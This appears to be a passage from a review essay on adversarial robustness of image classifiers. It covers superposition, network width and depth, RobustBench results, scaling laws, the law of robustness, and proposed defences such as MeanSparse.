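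Adversarial training may well make networks drop features, as Elimadi found in toy models. A network that stopped representing faint patterns would be easier to reconstruct even if its remaining features overlapped as much as before. Ilyas and colleagues would therefore also expect the lower error.

A language-model experiment suggests another possible cause. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained copies of GPT-2 further on identical text, with and without attacks on the vectors that represent each token. Autoencoders reconstructed the robust model's representations with 2.65 per cent less error. The variance along the representation's main directions also fell off faster as adversarial training became stronger. Elimadi takes this second result, which doesn't depend on autoencoders, as confirmation that the robust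 representations are simpler. But the variation was also concentrated in fewer directions, which could make representations easier to reconstruct without any change in how features overlap.

Simpler representations also didn't always mean a simpler computation. Elimadi looked for the connections that GPT-2 needs to work out which of two people named in a sentence is receiving something. Recovering 95 per cent of this behaviour took 2,000 connections in the robust model and 16,000 in the standard model, but recovering 70 per cent took 1,000 in the robust model and only 512 in the standard model.

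The effective number of features that Bereska and colleagues calculated is a different kind of measure. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activity, it equals

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as four, but if one has 70 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each, they count as about 2.6. On toy models, where the true arrangement was known, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the amount of superposition.

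In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the effective number of features by up to half in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deepest ones. In networks a quarter as wide, the increase in the deep layers disappeared. The researchers suggest that early layers drop features that are easy to exploit, while deep layers with spare capacity can add features that help with defence.

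These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet is a harder task than CIFAR-10, and adversarial training tends to reduce the effective number of features on harder tasks. Reconstruction error can also fall while the effective number of features rises, if a robust network activates fewer features per image but uses a greater variety of them across the dataset. Neither measure directly records the angles between features.

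A more direct approach would be to train networks with monosemantic features, where each coordinate responds to only one kind of thing. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that such features make models more robust, and explains the benefit using networks trained on wrong labels. When 90 per cent of the labels were wrong, the classifiers that did best relied more on monosemantic features. But unlike adversarial examples, wrong labels are not designed to exploit a particular network.

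### Width and depth

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 image networks and compared designs that needed the same amount of computation. Robust accuracy rose as the networks became deeper and narrower, peaked when depth made up about 70 per cent of the sum of their depth and width scores, then fell rapidly. One deep, narrow network was more robust than a standard wide one with 14 times as many parameters. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if narrow layers made networks less robust by forcing features to share dimensions.

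The effect of narrowing a network on its robustness also depends on where it is narrowed. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, adversarially trained a wide network with three stages and varied the width of one stage at a time. Narrowing either of the first two stages reduced robustness, but narrowing the last stage to 40 per cent of its original width improved it. When the last stage was narrowed to 20 per cent, robustness fell again.

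They attribute the benefit to sensitivity. In their analysis, a layer with h inputs and h outputs can stretch a change in its input by at most about 2√h × σ, where σ is the typical size of a weight, so wider layers can be more sensitive. But standard initialisation makes σ proportional to 1/√h, which cancels the effect of width. The explanation therefore works only if training makes the weights of wide layers larger than this scaling gives.

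These findings count against the rule that wider networks are safer, but they are only moderate evidence against superposition. A deep network could spread its features over more layers, so that each layer has fewer features per dimension. A narrow layer must pack information more densely if it carries the same information about an image, but it may carry less, especially after adversarial training. Neither study measured how many features the layers represented or how much those features overlapped.

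These networks also had enough dimensions for their classes. In the smallest of the deep, narrow designs that Huang, Lu and colleagues recommend, the last stage has a width factor of 3, which in this type of network means 192 channels, far more than the ten CIFAR-10 classes need.

### Changing the overlap and nothing else

A decisive experiment would change how much features overlap inside a trained image network, keep everything else the same, and measure robust accuracy. The networks would need to represent the same features and have similar ordinary accuracy. Their layers would also need the same singular values, because otherwise oversensitive directions could explain any difference in robustness.

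Nobody seems to have directly changed superposition in hidden layers and measured the effect on robustness. Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in real networks, so they could only change robustness and look for an effect on their proxy. Controlling it is hard partly because the true features are unknown, and the directions an autoencoder finds depend partly on its dictionary size. Networks also adapt. A wider layer may fill up with new features, as the deep layers of ResNet-18 apparently did under adversarial training. Forcing all features to right angles may make the network drop some, and if it dropped the fragile ones, robustness would improve for reasons unrelated to interference.

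Bereska and colleagues suggest replacing a network's usual activation function with one that discourages superposition, then measuring robustness. Researchers would also have to try attacks that don't use gradients, since a new activation function can make gradients less useful to an attacker without making the network more robust.

The experiment is already feasible for class vectors. Researchers could add a five-dimensional layer before ResNet-50's class scores and fix the ten class vectors in advance. Stevinson and colleagues found that such a layer lowered the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point. One group of networks would use five opposite pairs of vectors, with each pair at right angles to the others. Another would use vectors spread just as evenly over the five dimensions but with many partial overlaps. Both arrangements have five singular values of √2,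 so any consistent difference in robust accuracy would have to come from the angles or from how the earlier layers adapt to them.

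## Can vulnerability be removed, and at what cost?

Adversarial examples may be inevitable, avoidable only with major trade-offs, or caused by flaws in current training methods. Concentration of measure doesn't make them inevitable for photographs. Prescott and colleagues estimated that it would allow a CIFAR-10 classifier to be more than 93 per cent robust to perturbations of 8/255, though nobody has trained a network that comes close. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists when each class is concentrated in its own small region.

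*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) publicly ranks defended image classifiers. It tests each one with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks, and lowers its score if someone finds a better attack. The table gives the best scores as of February 2026. Its last column comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the ranked models' accuracy on ordinary images with that of undefended networks of the same or similar design.

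| Images and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model's ordinary accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy, all ranked models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 8.5 points |

In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the same CIFAR-10 model first. Bunzel reports a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28 per cent, for the MeanSparse defence, but RobustBench lists that model at 73.10 per cent.

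At 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 model from 2019 scores 59.53 per cent, the best from 2020 scores 65.87, and the best from 2023 scores 71.07. Bunzel notes that the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. Progress may have continued without researchers submitting their models.

### More of the same training

Nearly all the leading models use adversarial training. It is expensive, because attacking every training image with ten gradient steps makes each round of training about nine times as costly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far larger networks and more data could take it. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, then fitted the loss under attack with the formula

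loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Poorer synthetic images increase both B and E.

The formula helped them use computing power more efficiently. An earlier network with 267 million parameters had a robust accuracy of 70.69 per cent. With the same training computation, they reached 71.59 per cent using 79 million parameters and more images. A larger network, trained on 500 million samples, set the record of 73.71 per cent.

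The fitted curve levels off at about 90 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their record model needed. This would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong, and it covers only one training method and one family of networks. The estimate is evidence that present training is inefficient, not that robustness is impossible, and they call for better algorithms and network designs.

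### Attacked images that no longer show their label

Some of the shortfall comes from invalid images in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the AI model GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that the record model got wrong. They counted an image as valid if at least two of these four raters, or one confident person, chose the original label. The other 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had made the image look recognisably like an object of another class.

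An image whose correct label has changed isn't an adversarial example, so counting it as a failure understates the network's robustness. Without these images, the record model's robust accuracy is 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49 per cent. The remaining 1,902 errors, 72 per cent of the original total, are real failures.

People's average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46 per cent if they correctly classified every attacked image outside the 2,629 difficult ones. This implies an accuracy of about 64 per cent on the difficult images. Their accuracy on these images before the attack was higher but far from perfect, so the attack didn't cause all of their mistakes.

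The human figure is very close to the fitted curve's ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as a sign that invalid images cause the ceiling. The agreement may be partly a coincidence. The attack was aimed at one particular network, and the attacker had nothing more to gain once that network failed. Against a network with more human-like vision, an attack would have fewer ways to succeed without changing what people see, so a larger share of its successes might be invalid. The ceiling for a perfect network could then be below 90 per cent. The estimate is also rough because there were only three human raters, all from the research team.

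Tramèr and colleagues cited evidence that people start to see different objects in CIFAR-10 images at changes of about 25/255. The two findings are compatible if images differ in how close they are to another class. A small, blurred picture of a deer may need only a slight change to look like a horse.

### Can small changes fool people?

Robust vision seems possible, since the attacks that defeat a standard network usually don't change how a photograph looks to people. But the comparison is unequal because an attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a brain's, so attacks on people have to be developed on a network and then transferred.

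Attacks built on networks can transfer to people. Bartoldson and colleagues describe experiments by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in which attacks on ordinary networks fooled people who had only a limited time to look. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) fooled people even without a time limit, using small L2 changes to ImageNet photographs, and succeeded more often when they built the attack on an adversarially trained network. Guo and colleagues (2022) found that primate neurons are also susceptible to adversarial attacks.

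Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that small perturbations bias people's choices, which is a weaker effect than causing wrong answers. For example, someone asked which of two pictures of a vase looks more like a cat could favor the one perturbed toward "cat" while still calling both pictures vases. A consistent bias would mean that people respond to some of the patterns that networks use, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. It wouldn't mean that human vision fails as badly as a standard network.

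The results from adversarially trained networks also fit the view that standard networks have overly broad concepts. If adversarial training makes a network's concept of "dog" more like a person's, an attack has to make the image look noticeably more like a dog to people. Human performance is good evidence that networks can improve, but none of these experiments gives a robust accuracy for people, so nobody knows exactly how high the human standard is.

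### The law of robustness

Removing vulnerability may require much larger networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a minimum size for networks that fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose a network with p parameters learns from n examples in d dimensions, and the labels are partly random. If the network fits the examples so closely that it must have fitted some of the noise, its Lipschitz constant (the most it can stretch any change to its input) is at least of the order of

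√(nd/p).

Fitting n examples of dimension d takes only about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n or d, takes about nd. The nd estimate leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor for how much of the noise the network fits.

The proof starts with a single function f whose Lipschitz constant is L, and with labels that are +1 or −1 at random. When the data show concentration of measure, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. It therefore can't be near +1 on a large share of them and near −1 on another large share, and at least one of these shares must be smaller than about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half of the n examples have each label, so the chance that f fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits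 is then at most about

exp(p − nd/L²),

which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters. Ignoring constant factors, a network with a hundredth as many would have a Lipschitz constant at least ten times as large. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law applies almost unchanged to a small network trained to imitate a large robust one.

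The number of pixels may be the wrong value for d. The proof uses dimension only through concentration of measure, and images that vary in 20 ways may be no more concentrated than other 20-dimensional data. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law provably holds on some curved surfaces with the surface's own dimension. With Pope and colleagues' estimate of 13 to 26 intrinsic dimensions for CIFAR-10, nd falls to between 650,000 and 1.3 million. The scale of the data also matters, because data on a sphere of radius r behave as if they had d/r² dimensions. Halving the radius therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the dimension.

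Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published results on handwritten digits, but called the comparison highly speculative. If the digit data has 15 to 150 effective dimensions, the law requires about one million to ten million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at around three million. The law's estimate roughly matches these results, and is much closer than the estimate of about 10,000 parameters based on the number of examples alone.

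For ImageNet, they estimated that a robust model would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, at a time when adversarially trained networks had at most about a billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small. But the estimate assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. With 14 million images, as they count them, and Pope and colleagues' estimate of 26 to 43 dimensions, a model would need only 360 million to 600 million parameters. Because the effective dimension is uncertain by more than a factor of ten, it is unclear whether networks are too small.

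On CIFAR-10, size is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The earlier network had 267 million parameters, more than the 154 million the law requires, yet its robust accuracy was only 70.69 per cent. This is consistent with the law, which gives a minimum size but doesn't guarantee that training a network of that size will find a smooth function. The minimum grows with the number of training examples, so it is higher for recent models that train on millions of synthetic images. But the law doesn't apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise.

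Bartoldson and colleagues found that, with good synthetic data, the best network size and the best dataset size grow at about the same rate. We would expect this from p = nd, but it is weak evidence for that relation, because language models follow a similar rule without adversarial training.

### Smooth on the training data only

A function can satisfy the law by memorising the training set and still be useless on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough by placing a smooth bump around each training example, with a height equal to the example's label. Storing the bumps' positions and heights takes n(d + 1) numbers. The resulting function fits every example, and small changes to those examples hardly affect its output. But random points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that a new point almost never lands on a bump, and the function outputs zero everywhere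 else.

Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between a smooth fit and robust accuracy on new data as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, work on it using squared error as the loss. If labels have noise of variance σ², no function can have an average loss below σ² on new data. On the training data, a function with loss R and Lipschitz constant L has a loss of at most

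(√R + Lρ)²

under attacks of L2 length ρ. With σ² = 0.04, R = 0.01, L = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the loss under attack is at most 0.0225 on the training data and at least 0.04 on new data. Making the function smoother widens this guaranteed gap, because smoothness also protects the noise that the function has memorised.

The law also depends on concentration of measure, which photographs may lack. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for data in general, about n parameters may be enough to fit n examples smoothly. Its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows only as n^(1/d), where d is the dimension of the data. For 50,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions and 1.7 in 20, so the bound hardly restricts a network. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the original law to networks with several outputs, to data that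 is less concentrated or comes from different sources, and to examples that depend on one another. These extensions make the law more realistic, but they don't establish whether photographs are concentrated enough for it to apply.

### What more room for features would cost

The superposition view implies a different tradeoff, between robustness and capacity. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition lets a network of a given size represent more features, so a network made robust by removing superposition can represent fewer. They think this would explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

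The earlier formula for interference roughly estimates how many dimensions a layer must add, or how many features it must lose, to become less vulnerable. The attacker's gain is √(n/m − 1), which is 2 for n = 100 features in m = 20 dimensions. Widening the layer to 50 dimensions or keeping only 40 features would reduce the gain to 1. Removing it entirely would require 100 dimensions or dropping 80 features. Making two successive layers five times as wide multiplies the number of weights between them by 25.

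Under the superposition view, the network size needed for robustness depends on the number of features, whereas under the law of robustness it depends on the number of training examples. Doubling the training set with more pictures of the same kind would double the number of parameters that the law requires. Under the superposition view, the network would not need to be larger unless it learned new features from the added pictures.

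Under both accounts, a large enough network could be robust without losing accuracy. But if attacks use real patterns, and some of the most predictive patterns in photographs are fragile, a network that ignores the fragile ones will make more mistakes, whatever its size. The robust classifier in the earlier example with two coordinates made more mistakes for this reason.

Bunzel's figures fit both kinds of explanation. The record CIFAR-10 model has an ordinary accuracy of 93.68 per cent, about two points below comparable undefended networks, whereas the average loss is 7.6 points. The best undefended model of any design reaches 99.50 per cent. Extra capacity could explain the record model's smaller-than-average loss, but so could the hundreds of millions of synthetic images it trained on, which the undefended networks did not have. The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, perhaps because 100 classes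 need more features than ten, though CIFAR-100 also has fewer examples of each class.

Combining two networks can reduce the loss. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, correctly classifies 95.19 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and has a robust accuracy of 69.71 per cent. Its accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the record model's on ordinary images and 4 points lower under attack. A system can therefore still use some of the fragile patterns to classify ordinary images while keeping most of its robustness.

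Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on foggy images as well as on ordinary ones. Croce and colleagues tested a standard network and three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard network classified 74.4 per cent correctly, while the others classified between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent correctly. Fog is an exception, since adversarial training helps on average across common corruptions, but poor accuracy in fog would matter a great deal for a driverless car.

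### Do the proposed remedies work?

A convincing test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, one designed by someone who knows how the defence works. Many defences only make gradients harder to follow, so RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation procedure on each input. By this standard, adversarial training is the only remedy following from the geometric views that has so far produced high robust accuracy on photographs, and it predates most of those views.

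The work on feature averaging implies that finer labels should improve robustness, and they did when Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ten labels instead of two. But finer labels alone provide little robustness. In the RobustBench table, a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a robust accuracy of 0.00 per cent against perturbations of up to 4/255.

If the superposition view is right, wider layers or feature directions at right angles should reduce vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues eliminated adversarial examples in an artificial task by giving the classes more room, but this hardly helped their image networks. Nobody seems to have tested keeping feature directions at right angles throughout a large image network as a defence.

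Stevinson and colleagues' transformers remained fragile even with enough weight decay to remove almost all trace of their initial weights, although the off-data view implies that weight decay and smaller initial weights should help.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks can't become fully robust until their concepts are as narrow as human ones. Their evidence is a correlation across existing networks. They don't offer a separate way to narrow concepts, so they propose a goal for defences without yet providing a defence that can be tested against attacks.

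*MeanSparse* (2024) comes closest to testing a defence that works on features. It takes an adversarially trained network and replaces feature values near their average with the average itself. This should block many small false signals, much as a negative bias does in the toy models of superposition. The paper's adaptive attack avoids changing the features that the defence blocks, leaving it less to remove. The defence raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 51.56 per cent to 53.56 per cent at one strength and 55.26 per cent at another, taking the lowest result under attack in each case.

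That gain may not have lasted. Bunzel lists MeanSparse models with accuracies under AutoAttack of 75.28 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 62.12 per cent on ImageNet, both of which would be records. RobustBench lists the same models at 73.10 and 58.92 per cent. What appear to be the same networks without MeanSparse score slightly higher, at 73.71 and 59.56 per cent. The pattern is the same for CIFAR-100 and L2 attacks. A stronger attack probably explains the lower figures, though RobustBench doesn't give a reason for them.

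Controlling operator norms, the most that each layer can stretch a change, is different because it can prove robustness. As with search results, no change of L2 length below m/K can overturn a lead of m, where K is the most that the lead can fall per unit of change. This holds even against adaptive attacks, but it is hard to make m/K large enough to be useful. To cover every L-infinity change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the guarantee would have to reach an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 in RobustBench's L2 test.

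Computing K exactly is intractable in general, even for very simple networks, so designers use upper bounds. These can be loose. Barsbey and colleagues derived a bound on the loss under attack that was about ten times too high, even in small networks. If K is overestimated tenfold, the guaranteed distance is ten times too short. A designer can compensate by forcing the norms down during training, but a network that can't stretch distances much also has trouble separating classes that look alike.
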